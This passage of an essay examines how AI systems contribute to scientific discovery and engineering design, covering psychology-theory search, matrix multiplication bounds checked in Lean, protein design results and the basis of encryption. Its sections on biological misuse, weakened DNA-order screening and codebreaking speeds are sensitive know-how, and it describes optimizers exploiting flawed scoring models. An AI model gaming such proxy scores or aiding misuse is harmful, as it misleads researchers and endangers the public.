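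AutoCog added evidence that diminishing sensitivity also applies to expert ratings. Jagadish and colleagues call this result "a new and confirmed fact about how people decide", though they acknowledge that diminishing sensitivity is central to prospect theory, a leading modern account of choice. Daniel Bernoulli had already argued in 1738 that an extra coin is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one.

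The parallel system is Auto-Psych, which Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, applied to three kinds of judgement. An outer loop chooses the questions to put to people by their expected information gain,

EIG = H(M) − average of H(M | answer),

where H(M) is the uncertainty about which model M is right, before and after seeing an answer. If two equally likely theories both predict that 70% of people will choose the left option, an answer tells the system nothing. If one theory is certain of left and the other of right, a single answer settles the matter. An inner loop then looks for ways in which the best theory's simulated data differ from the real answers, and language models write new theories to remove the differences.

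In one domain, people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. All three runs, with 359 participants in total, produced theories that fitted these judgments better than four theories from the literature. The best new theory has 17 general parameters and six more for each person, while the most complex older theory has seven parameters and doesn't account for individual differences. Some of the improvement may come from modelling those differences. The scoring method guards against overfitting. The team also removed mechanisms one at a time and found that several were unnecessary, but what remained was still more complex than any of the older theories.

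In another domain, people guessed which object a speaker meant. The team registered a comparison in advance and tested 1,108 new participants. Two of the three discovered theories beat the best starting theory. The comparison was demanding because Auto-Psych had itself written the best starting theories from data in five earlier papers. But the winning theory included a term for whether the pictures were in colour, even though all of them were. The third domain used existing answers from people guessing the rule behind a set of numbers, and Auto-Psych beat the published theories there too.

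New experiments in this kind of psychology are cheap compared with carving propellers, but both systems relied on people to define the task and the range of possible experiments. A theory of choice is easy to misuse, because a shop could rearrange its product ratings the same day it learned of the theory. The effects that AutoCog found are small, which limits the harm. Prystawski and colleagues worry more that if researchers all use the same few AI models, good theories that those models rarely propose may never be tested.

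### Whether prediction without understanding is discovery

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), Krenn and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle experiment and every chemical reaction. They think it would revolutionise science and technology, but that scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions. In *Automating the practice of science* (2025), Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues argue that whether accurate prediction is enough depends on the purpose. The case for automation is stronger in engineering, where prediction and control may be enough, than in basic science, where understanding may matter more than extra accuracy. Programs that predict protein structures are already useful to biologists who can't follow how the programs make their predictions.

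A result can be a discovery even if no one fully understands why it holds. Kepler's third law gives no cause for the motion of the planets, and Newton could not explain why masses attract each other, but Kepler's law and Newton's law of gravitation were clearly discoveries. A more useful question is how far a result applies beyond the data that led to it.

Mario Krenn's own work in physics shows how design can lead to that kind of result. His programs search for experimental set-ups that will produce a desired quantum state or detect gravitational waves more sensitively, and physicists have built many of these set-ups in laboratories. This is engineering design, because the laws are known and a computer can calculate with them. But a solution that no human could find must contain some new idea. In 2017 Krenn's group found in the computer's designs a new way to entangle photons. The group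 usually needs weeks to understand why such a design works.

Krenn's group drew on the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. The group wrote Theseus, a program introduced in 2021 that represents each experiment as a graph and removes every unnecessary part. One of its designs was for particles with two possible states. The physicists saw at once why it worked and turned it into a general principle, which they extended to particles with more states.

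The cheapest checker for a proposed law is its fit to old data, but Hall's exponent and the ellipse-fitting network both did well on that. A new experiment is harder to pass, and may take a few dozen paid volunteers or a wait for an eclipse. Carrying an explanation over to a different kind of case can reveal even more. Kepler's law also holds for the moons of Jupiter, but with a different constant, and Newton's law explains why:

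a³/T² = GM/4π²,

where M is the mass of the body in the middle. Jupiter's moon Io has a = 0.002819 and T = 0.004844 in the units used for the planets. So a³/T² is about 0.00095 instead of 1, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Nobody could have weighed Jupiter by fitting a better curve to the planets.

A program can score how well a law fits data in a fraction of a second, but nobody has found a good way to compute how well an explanation carries over to other cases. Krenn and Champion have turned de Regt's criterion into a test of whether an AI system can teach what it has found, but they concede that the test doesn't scale. A program that searches for laws therefore can't use the test to sort through millions of candidates, the way a design program uses a simulator.

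## Matrix multiplication, a faster method and a proof of its limit

A physicist can't compute how well an explanation carries over to new cases, but a mathematician can check a general truth exactly when the whole proof is written out. Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, is a mathematical problem that involves both design and discovery. People have looked for faster methods since the 1960s. Finding one resembles engineering design, because a single working method is enough. Proving that no faster method exists is a discovery, because the claim covers every possible method.

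### Seven multiplications instead of eight

To multiply two matrices A and B, a program combines each row of A with each column of B. For two-by-two matrices the four entries of the product are

c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁  c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂
c₂₁ = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁  c₂₂ = a₂₁b₁₂ + a₂₂b₂₂,

which takes eight multiplications. With n rows and n columns there are n² entries, each needing n multiplications, so the total is n³.

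In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do the two-by-two case with seven:

m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
m₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries then need only addition and subtraction:

c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇  c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄  c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Anyone can check this by expanding the brackets. For c₁₂, m₃ + m₅ = a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel.

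The saving grows because each a and b can itself be a block of a larger matrix. A program can cut a big matrix into four blocks, multiply the blocks with Strassen's formulas, and do each of those seven multiplications the same way. A matrix with n = 2ᵏ rows then takes

7ᵏ = n^(log₂ 7) ≈ n^2.807

multiplications. For 1,024 rows that is 282 million instead of 1,074 million. Strassen's formulas use more additions, but adding two matrices takes only n² steps, so this does not affect the exponent.

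The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power of n that the number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices can get arbitrarily close to as n grows. It is at least 2, because any method must write down the n² entries of the answer. Constant factors don't affect ω, so a method that takes a billion times n^2.3 steps counts as better than Strassen's, even though it would be slower on any matrix that fits in a computer.

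### Search with automatic scoring

A scheme that multiplies m-by-m matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log m. A program can check the scheme almost instantly by expanding the formulas and comparing them with the definition. This check is ideal for automation because it is complete, unlike the simulators used for the floating foundation. The hard part is finding the scheme. Virginia Vassilevska Williams, who worked on several of the records, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) that even the three-by-three case had not been fully solved.

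DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search as a single-player game. Each move added one multiplication to the scheme, and the goal was to complete a correct scheme in as few moves as possible. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic with only 0 and 1, AlphaTensor needed 47 multiplications, while applying Strassen's method twice takes 49. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon published a reply, which *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022) calls "understatedly snarky". They cut AlphaTensor's scheme for five-by-five matrices from 96 multiplications to 95.

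AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, searched less directly. Language models rewrote a program that looks for multiplication schemes, and the system kept the versions that found better schemes. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Google also used it to speed up training of its AI models.

Neither system improved the best known exponent, because mathematicians had long since overtaken small schemes with less direct methods.

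| Date | Result | Exponent it gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | Strassen: 7 multiplications for 2×2 | 2.807 |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor: 47 for 4×4, with 0 and 1 only | 2.777 |
| 2024 | Mathematicians' best bound | about 2.371 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve: 48 for 4×4, complex numbers | 2.792 |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind's bound | 2.37117 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's bound | 2.25 |

### A method that nobody had written down

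In early October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved that ω is at most 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers. This lowered the bound on the exponent by more than researchers had managed in the previous 40 years. According to Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, the proof was non-constructive. It showed that fast enough methods exist without giving one, so it was not a design in the usual sense.

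Outside researchers did the design work within a month. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound from complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system with the usual four operations. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an explicit method, as did Pass. Pass's method relies on packings, which are ways to get the results of many polynomial multiplications from fewer of them. Combining packings reduces the number of multiplications further and eventually produces formulas like Strassen's that a program can apply block by block. For any γ > 0, this gives a method that takes at most a constant times n^(9/4 + γ) operations.

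So even the half of the problem that looks like engineering began with a general theorem, which people then turned into something a computer could run in principle. Bunge's order, in which a law comes first and a working rule follows from it, fits this case better than it fits the steam engine.

Amanov and colleagues also proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's argument could not give an exponent below 9/4. An argument with different ingredients might still give a lower one.

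### Why nobody can do better than 9/4

OpenAI settled the question on 24 November with a 111-page manuscript by an unreleased model. It proved that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. It also proved that for any n of at least 2, a method needs at least

n^(9/4) / 2

multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For 16-by-16 matrices that is 256, while Strassen's method uses 2,401. The bound is weak for small matrices. In the two-by-two case it gives 3, although mathematicians showed in 1971 that seven are necessary.

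Trying out methods could never have led to this result, however many a program tried, just as tinkering with steam engines could not have led to Carnot's limit. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, outlines the proof, which works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method beats 9/4 by a fixed margin.
2. Take a network of small components that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Sorting the list is one way to build such a network.
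3. The supposed method would make it possible to shrink the network, and then to shrink it again, as often as anyone liked.
4. A separate theorem sets a minimum cost for such networks. Enough shrinking would take the cost below the minimum, so the supposed method can't exist.

This proof surprised specialists more than the faster method did. Earlier lower bounds were only a constant times n², such as 2.5n², so they did not rule out an exponent of 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had not expected proving a lower bound with any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Bill Gasarch had thought that a few weeks without a better method would suggest that 2.25 was the answer. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch admits never considering that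 someone might prove it, and compares this with trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. For centuries people were sure that trisection was impossible but had no idea what a proof would look like.

### How Lean checks a proof

Few people could check 111 pages of new mathematics by reading them, so OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

Programming languages give each value a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and reject a program that tries to divide a word by three. In Lean a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. For example, a proof that m is even consists of a number j together with a proof that m = 2j. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, somebody writes a function that takes j for the first number and k for the second, and returns j + k with a proof that 2j + 2k = 2(j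 + k). A small program called the kernel checks that the types match at every step. If they do, the proof is correct, whether a person, a search program or an unreliable language model wrote it.

Checking a proof takes much less work than searching for one because the checker never has to choose between moves. If a proof has 50 steps and ten moves look plausible at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, but the kernel checks only the 50 steps of the proof it is given.

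The proof about matrices is much longer than that. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how a small independent project rebuilt it from 257,771 lines of Lean and ran it through two separately written checkers, which both accepted it. The proof has no gaps and assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

People still have to read the statement, because a correct proof of the wrong statement is no use, but that is far less reading than the whole proof. Maier read the file that defines the problem and found it short and readable. The Lean version covers the exponent for methods that add, subtract and multiply. It does not cover methods that also divide, or the exact bound of n^(9/4)/2, so readers have to rely on the manuscript for those.

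Writing a proof in this form used to take a great deal of work. Thomas Hales and a large team spent 11 years, until 2014, putting a proof about the densest packing of spheres into a form that two other proof checkers could verify. AI has greatly reduced that work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate from August 2026 that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices. The model then wrote all ten proofs in Lean. The checking matters. In October, OpenAI had to withdraw three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

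### Whether discovery comes later

On this problem, AI did succeed at design first. AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve improved small schemes years before any AI system proved a strong lower bound. One likely reason is that their checker gave a score. A search program can rank a scheme with 48 multiplications above one with 49 and continue from there. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so one with a single missing step fails just as nonsense does. A model can make measurable progress by proving smaller results along the way, but it first has to choose useful ones, which takes some of the research taste that, under the simple thesis, is left to people.

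By late 2026 the gap had shrunk to about seven weeks, the time between OpenAI's faster method and its proof of the limit. The thesis that engineering will be automated first is therefore wrong as a general rule. An AI system had answered a question that had been open for more than half a century, and proving the theorem required no physical trials, while the AI-designed floating foundation still needed a prototype.

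The result is much weaker evidence about discovery in the natural sciences. The rules of algebra and logic are completely known, like the physics used in design. No program can check a proposed law of nature in the same way, and even GPT-6 Astra usually missed the altered law when it explored a simulated room. People also chose the question about matrices. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 research questions. The published manuscripts belong to 375 groups of results, so the model made publishable progress on roughly one question in ten. That is impressive for problems that experts had failed to solve, but it depended on mathematicians having written down thousands of precise questions.

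The faster method is also odd as engineering because nobody can use it. Its number of operations grows more slowly with n, but the constant factor is so large that ordinary computers gain nothing from it. Being unusable also makes it harmless, unlike a fast method for breaking encryption.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, before either of OpenAI's results on matrices, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration against the way AI companies use mathematical problems. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but object to solving them as a benchmark (full text in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).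 Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because whoever solved it had usually found a new method and could explain it.

More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. The classification of finite simple groups, a celebrated human proof, already runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will similarly interpret what AI systems produce.

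The faster method supports Nguyen's view, since several researchers explained and simplified it within weeks, without much help from OpenAI. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which ideas are new, and that OpenAI failed to do this in its October manuscripts.

The proof of the limit is a better example of what worries the medallists. Aaronson thinks people may need years to understand solutions like it. The manuscript also contained a second important result. Its theorem about lists implies that, for an input of length n, an ordinary circuit of yes-or-no gates needs more than a constant times n gates to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Researchers had been trying to prove a bound of this kind since the 1970s. The manuscript included the step from lists to circuits, so the model had done the mathematics.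 But Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI recognised the result's importance, and that two outside researchers, whom Go Check Yourself names as Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, pointed it out.

Engineers face a similar gap. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) borrows a term from software, where technical debt means the extra work caused later by code that someone wrote quickly and nobody fully understands. Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Cornelißen applies the medallists' argument to programming, where code can pass every test and its owners still can't change it safely.

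But a lack of understanding is more dangerous in engineering than in mathematics. A theorem that Lean has checked stays true whether or not anyone understands it, so mathematicians lose only insight. A wing or a floating platform has passed only the checks that somebody thought to include. Vincenti's group could explain the high drag on Puckett's wing because they understood boundary layers well enough to suspect friction. If nobody understands a design, engineers may not know which effect to test for until the design fails.

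## Protein prediction and protein design

Protein designers routinely make molecules that work without a compact theory of why they work. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or cutting DNA.

Proteins fold according to the ordinary physics of atoms, whose laws physicists have known since the 1920s. As with Durand's propellers, the difficulty is calculating with those laws. If each link in a chain of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Simulations that follow every atom can fold some small proteins, but they need enormous amounts of computing.

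### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned to get from sequence to shape by studying examples. Over half a century, biologists had worked out protein structures by experiment, often spending months or years on one. By 2020 their public archive, the Protein Data Bank, held about 170,000. The second version of AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on this archive, works roughly like this:

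1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. Suppose that a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75. A mutation that swaps one charge is more likely to survive if the other charge swaps too, so joint changes suggest that two positions are close together.
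3. It builds a table of how every pair of positions relates and revises it repeatedly, taking into account that if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
4. It turns the table into positions in space, feeds the result back in for further rounds, and estimates how reliable each part is.

During training, a computer compared each predicted structure with the measured one and adjusted the network to shrink the difference. In a 2020 blind contest on structures that experimenters had not yet published, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was about one ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom. Other groups have since built rivals. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* describes an atlas made with ESMFold2, whose developer, the research organisation Biohub, says it performs better than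 AlphaFold 3.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not how the protein folds into it or how long folding takes. It also often gives one shape for a protein that switches between several. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested how much physics such programs had learned. They altered a protein on the computer so that the pocket holding a small molecule lost the features that grip it. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still put the molecule in the pocket, presumably because it was there in so many of the structures used to train them.

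Biohub hypothesizes that a model trained on the sequences of all life will learn the rules by which proteins fold and interact. Its models may have learned some of them, but nobody has been able to extract a short list of rules, just as nobody could extract Newton's law from the transformer that predicted orbits. Still, a correct prediction of a natural protein's shape is a discovery, because it is a fact about nature that nobody knew. AlphaFold has produced many such facts, but no general law.

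### From a shape back to a sequence

A designer works in the opposite direction, starting with a job and looking for a protein sequence that will do it. The job is often to bind, or stick, to a chosen target, because many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it. A typical project first generates shapes that would fit against the target, then finds sequences likely to fold into those shapes. A prediction program checks whether each sequence is likely to fold and bind as intended, and a laboratory makes and tests the best candidates.

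Many different sequences fold into nearly the same shape, so the designer needs to find only one of them. The designer can also choose simple, stable shapes, while a program that predicts natural structures has to handle whatever evolution produced.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design protein shapes and sequences using reasoning and code. However, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 when predicting complete structures from sequences, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while ESMFold2 scored 0.93. A score below 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is wrong, so the model could help design proteins while being poor at predicting the shapes of existing ones.

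In the main laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind five human targets. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound. This success rate measures GPT-6.2 together with three specialized models. SolubleMPNN chose the amino acids, and Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 filtered the candidates before Onava made any.

凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) notes that RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, achieved 19% in its original paper. Only three of the five targets are the same, and GPT-6.2 got just nine of its 35 binders on those three, so the real gap may be wider than the overall rates suggest. GPT-6.2 did better when it started from a known structure and only had to write a new sequence. Faisal reports success rates of 85% for one target and 62% for another.

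How many designs would a laboratory have to test to be fairly sure of finding a binder? If each design independently has a probability p of binding, the chance that at least one of n designs binds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.11 that comes to 25.7, so 26 designs would be enough. But this assumes that every design has the same independent chance of success, which is optimistic, as the results for each target show. The last column assumes that the 322 designs were split evenly, about 64 per target.

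| Target | Designs that bound | Tests for a 95% chance of one binder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IL-17A | 18 | 10 |
| VEGF-A | 8 | 23 |
| PD-L1 | 5 | 37 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 | 63 |
| TrkA | 1 | 191 |

With 26 designs against TrkA, the chance of finding a binder would be only about one in three. Designs for one target also tend to fail together, as the motors in Drexler's example could. If they are all designed to bind the same unsuitable site on the target, making more of them will not help.

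A larger experiment shows the same unevenness. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs (27%) bound, with successes on 14 of 15 targets. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, had confirmed binding. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, the probability of 90 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion.

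Claude had up to 48 hours per session and thousands of hours of processor time, and it ran specialized programs that anyone can download. People gave it a long prompt about protein design but no further scientific guidance. Anthropic puts the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15%, though that average covers other targets. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two companies that tested the designs, judges Claude to be at least expert-level at operating design tools, which are notoriously hard to set up. Operating these tools is a narrower achievement than understanding proteins, but it saves specialists weeks of work.

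### Why a high score can mislead

A design program can score far more candidates than a laboratory can make, and when few of them would bind, even a fairly accurate scoring model can pass mostly failures. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 would bind, and the model passes 95% of the binders and 1% of the rest. Out of a million candidates, it passes 95 binders and about 10,000 failures, so fewer than 1% of the candidates it passes would bind.

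An optimizer can make matters worse because it changes each design to raise the score. The score can rise because the design has improved or because it has moved into a region where the scoring model is wrong, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Puckett's wing theory would have misled an optimizer in the same way. A second scoring model helps if its mistakes differ from the first's, but most models of protein structure were trained on the same archive.

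Yuanqi Du and colleagues address this problem in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (December 2025). They note that the scores scientists give an optimizer are imperfect proxies for what the scientists want. A search that rewards only predicted antibacterial activity, for example, may settle on molecules that are toxic or that chemists can't make. Their system, SAGA, has two loops. An inner loop searches for the best candidates under the current scores. In an outer loop, language models examine those candidates for flaws and write new scoring functions for the next search. Du's team applied SAGA to antibiotics, materials, DNA sequences and chemical processes, and found that revising the goals improved the results.

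SAGA automates the step in which an experienced engineer looks at an optimizer's answer and realises that a requirement is missing. But the new scores are also calculations, so the outer loop can correct only the faults it can detect. If no model in the system represents some effect in a living cell, both loops will miss it.

For this reason, designs still have to be tested in the laboratory. In an account of earlier work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI writes that computer-only evaluations of protein models are "often of limited value", because better scores may not make the proteins more useful. The scores do carry some information, since 49% of the designs that Claude had ranked first for their target bound to it, compared with 27% of all its designs. A laboratory test takes weeks and also measures only a proxy, because a protein that binds its target may still have no useful effect in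 a patient. OpenAI published no data on potency or toxicity.

### An enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a very different kind of biological result. Its researchers wanted to find unknown molecular machinery in nature. Such machinery has often turned out to be useful. For example, biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria. It turned out to be part of an immune system that recognises and cuts the DNA of viruses, and scientists made it into a tool for editing genes.

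About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases to study reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), they identified 3,500 candidate systems and chose 20 for further study. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that one agent noticed a series of DNA repeats while reading the sequence. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, but in early October Anthropic still did not know what the system does.

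Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed both the novelty and the autonomy. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes him as calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

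The dispute is weak evidence against the finding, which is more likely to be real if two groups came across the same system independently. But it does affect who deserves credit and how much we can learn about AI from the episode. If people told the agents which family of enzymes to search, they had already done some of the work that takes research taste, as BACON's programmers had when they supplied the right two columns of numbers.

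OpenAI's team could define success before the experiment, and laboratory tests could then show whether each design met that definition. It would hardly have mattered if somebody else had already made a similar protein, as long as this one worked. The enzyme system, by contrast, had to be real, new and interesting. Sequence data can help establish whether it is real. Whether it is new depends on what other people know, including what they have not published, so no experiment can settle that. Whether it is interesting depends mostly on its function, which may take far longer than 21 hours to determine.

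### Misuse and laboratory skill

AI could increase the danger of biological weapons by designing harmful molecules, advising people on laboratory work, or discovering biological facts that somebody misuses. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models would mainly increase the number of people able to cause harm, while specialized design tools would mainly increase the maximum harm that skilled people could cause.

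The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (March 2025) that AI tools could design relatively simple things such as toxins but not a new virus, and that producing anything still required laboratory work. The conclusion about viruses was out of date within six months, when researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 genomes, 16 worked. The researchers had started from a well-studied virus, and the model's training data excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, so this is a long way from designing a human disease. People who want to do harm may also have little need for new designs, since dangerous toxins and microbes already exist in nature.

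Design tools can also weaken the screening that companies making DNA to order use to catch requests for dangerous sequences. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that the screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful.

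Anthropic has withheld protein design from general users of Claude Fable 5 because of the risk of misuse. But the specialized programs that Claude ran are public, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Restricting a general model therefore keeps these tools awkward to use but still available. Sandbrink's two categories have also begun to merge. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, describes a single model that set records on three of four knowledge tests and also excelled at running protein-design software. SecureBio tested it with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so ordinary users would have had less help.

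Knowledge tests may overstate how useful AI advice is in the lab, because answering a written question is easier than noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about how to solve practical problems in experiments. In 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. SecureBio later found that an unreleased model had outscored every earlier model on the test.

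A randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gives more direct evidence. It followed 153 novices through a series of laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit. The models it tested were also more than a year older than those of late 2026.

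The trial suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi thought so important for nuclear weapons, still held most beginners back in biology. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the skill and may need only a missing piece of advice. Laboratory advice probably adds most to the risk for now, because it could help many more people and the same models can increasingly run the design tools. New findings probably add least in the short run, because they can take a long time to apply. About 25 years passed between the first report of CRISPR's repeats and its use as a gene-editing tool. However, AI could shorten such delays, and people can't screen for dangers they haven't recognised.

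People can also pay others to do laboratory work they lack the skill to do themselves. In Anthropic's protein experiment, two outside companies made and tested all 1,320 designs from computer files. Much of the protection against misuse therefore depends on whether suppliers check who is ordering and what they are ordering.

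## Weaknesses in encryption and flaws in software

Someone who misuses a protein design still needs a laboratory to make the protein, but an attack on a computer system can consist entirely of software. AI could help attackers by finding a new mathematical weakness in a cipher, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. That would be a discovery, and it could affect every system that uses the cipher. AI could also find a mistake in one program and exploit it, mostly with techniques that security experts already know. This is closer to engineering, although it also uncovers a fact that nobody had noticed.

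### Why encryption rests on unproved assumptions

Two people who have never met need a shared secret key to exchange private messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way to create one in public. In a simplified version, Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 2 and 101, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. Alice picks the secret number 9 and sends Bob the remainder of 2⁹, which is 7.
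2. Bob picks the secret number 20 and sends Alice the remainder of 2²⁰, which is 95.
3. Alice raises 95 to the 9th power and Bob raises 7 to the 20th. Both get 84, because both have calculated the remainder of 2^(9×20).

An eavesdropper sees 2, 101, 7 and 95, and must find which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 101. Trying every power takes seconds with numbers this small. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, Alice and Bob can still do their part quickly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the power. Many websites use a version based on points on an elliptic curve, which is secure with shorter numbers. RSA, an older system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, points out that puzzles like these secure the connections that a web browser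 marks with a padlock.

Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, and a proof that no fast method can solve them would also prove P ≠ NP. Cryptographers trust the problems because experts have tried for decades to solve them quickly and failed. That record is weaker evidence if AI can try ideas that people missed, as *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September.

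A better method could make an attack slightly faster or enormously faster. A common type of elliptic curve has about 2²⁵⁶ possible secret numbers, and the best published attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of that number. The table shows how long an attack would take on a billion computers that each do a billion steps a second. Only its first row describes a published method.

| Steps needed | Time |
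| --- | --- |
| 2¹²⁸ (square root) | 11 trillion years |
| 2¹¹⁸ (about 1,000 times fewer) | 10 billion years |
| 2⁸⁵·³ (cube root) | 18 months |
| 2⁶⁴ (fourth root) | 18 seconds |

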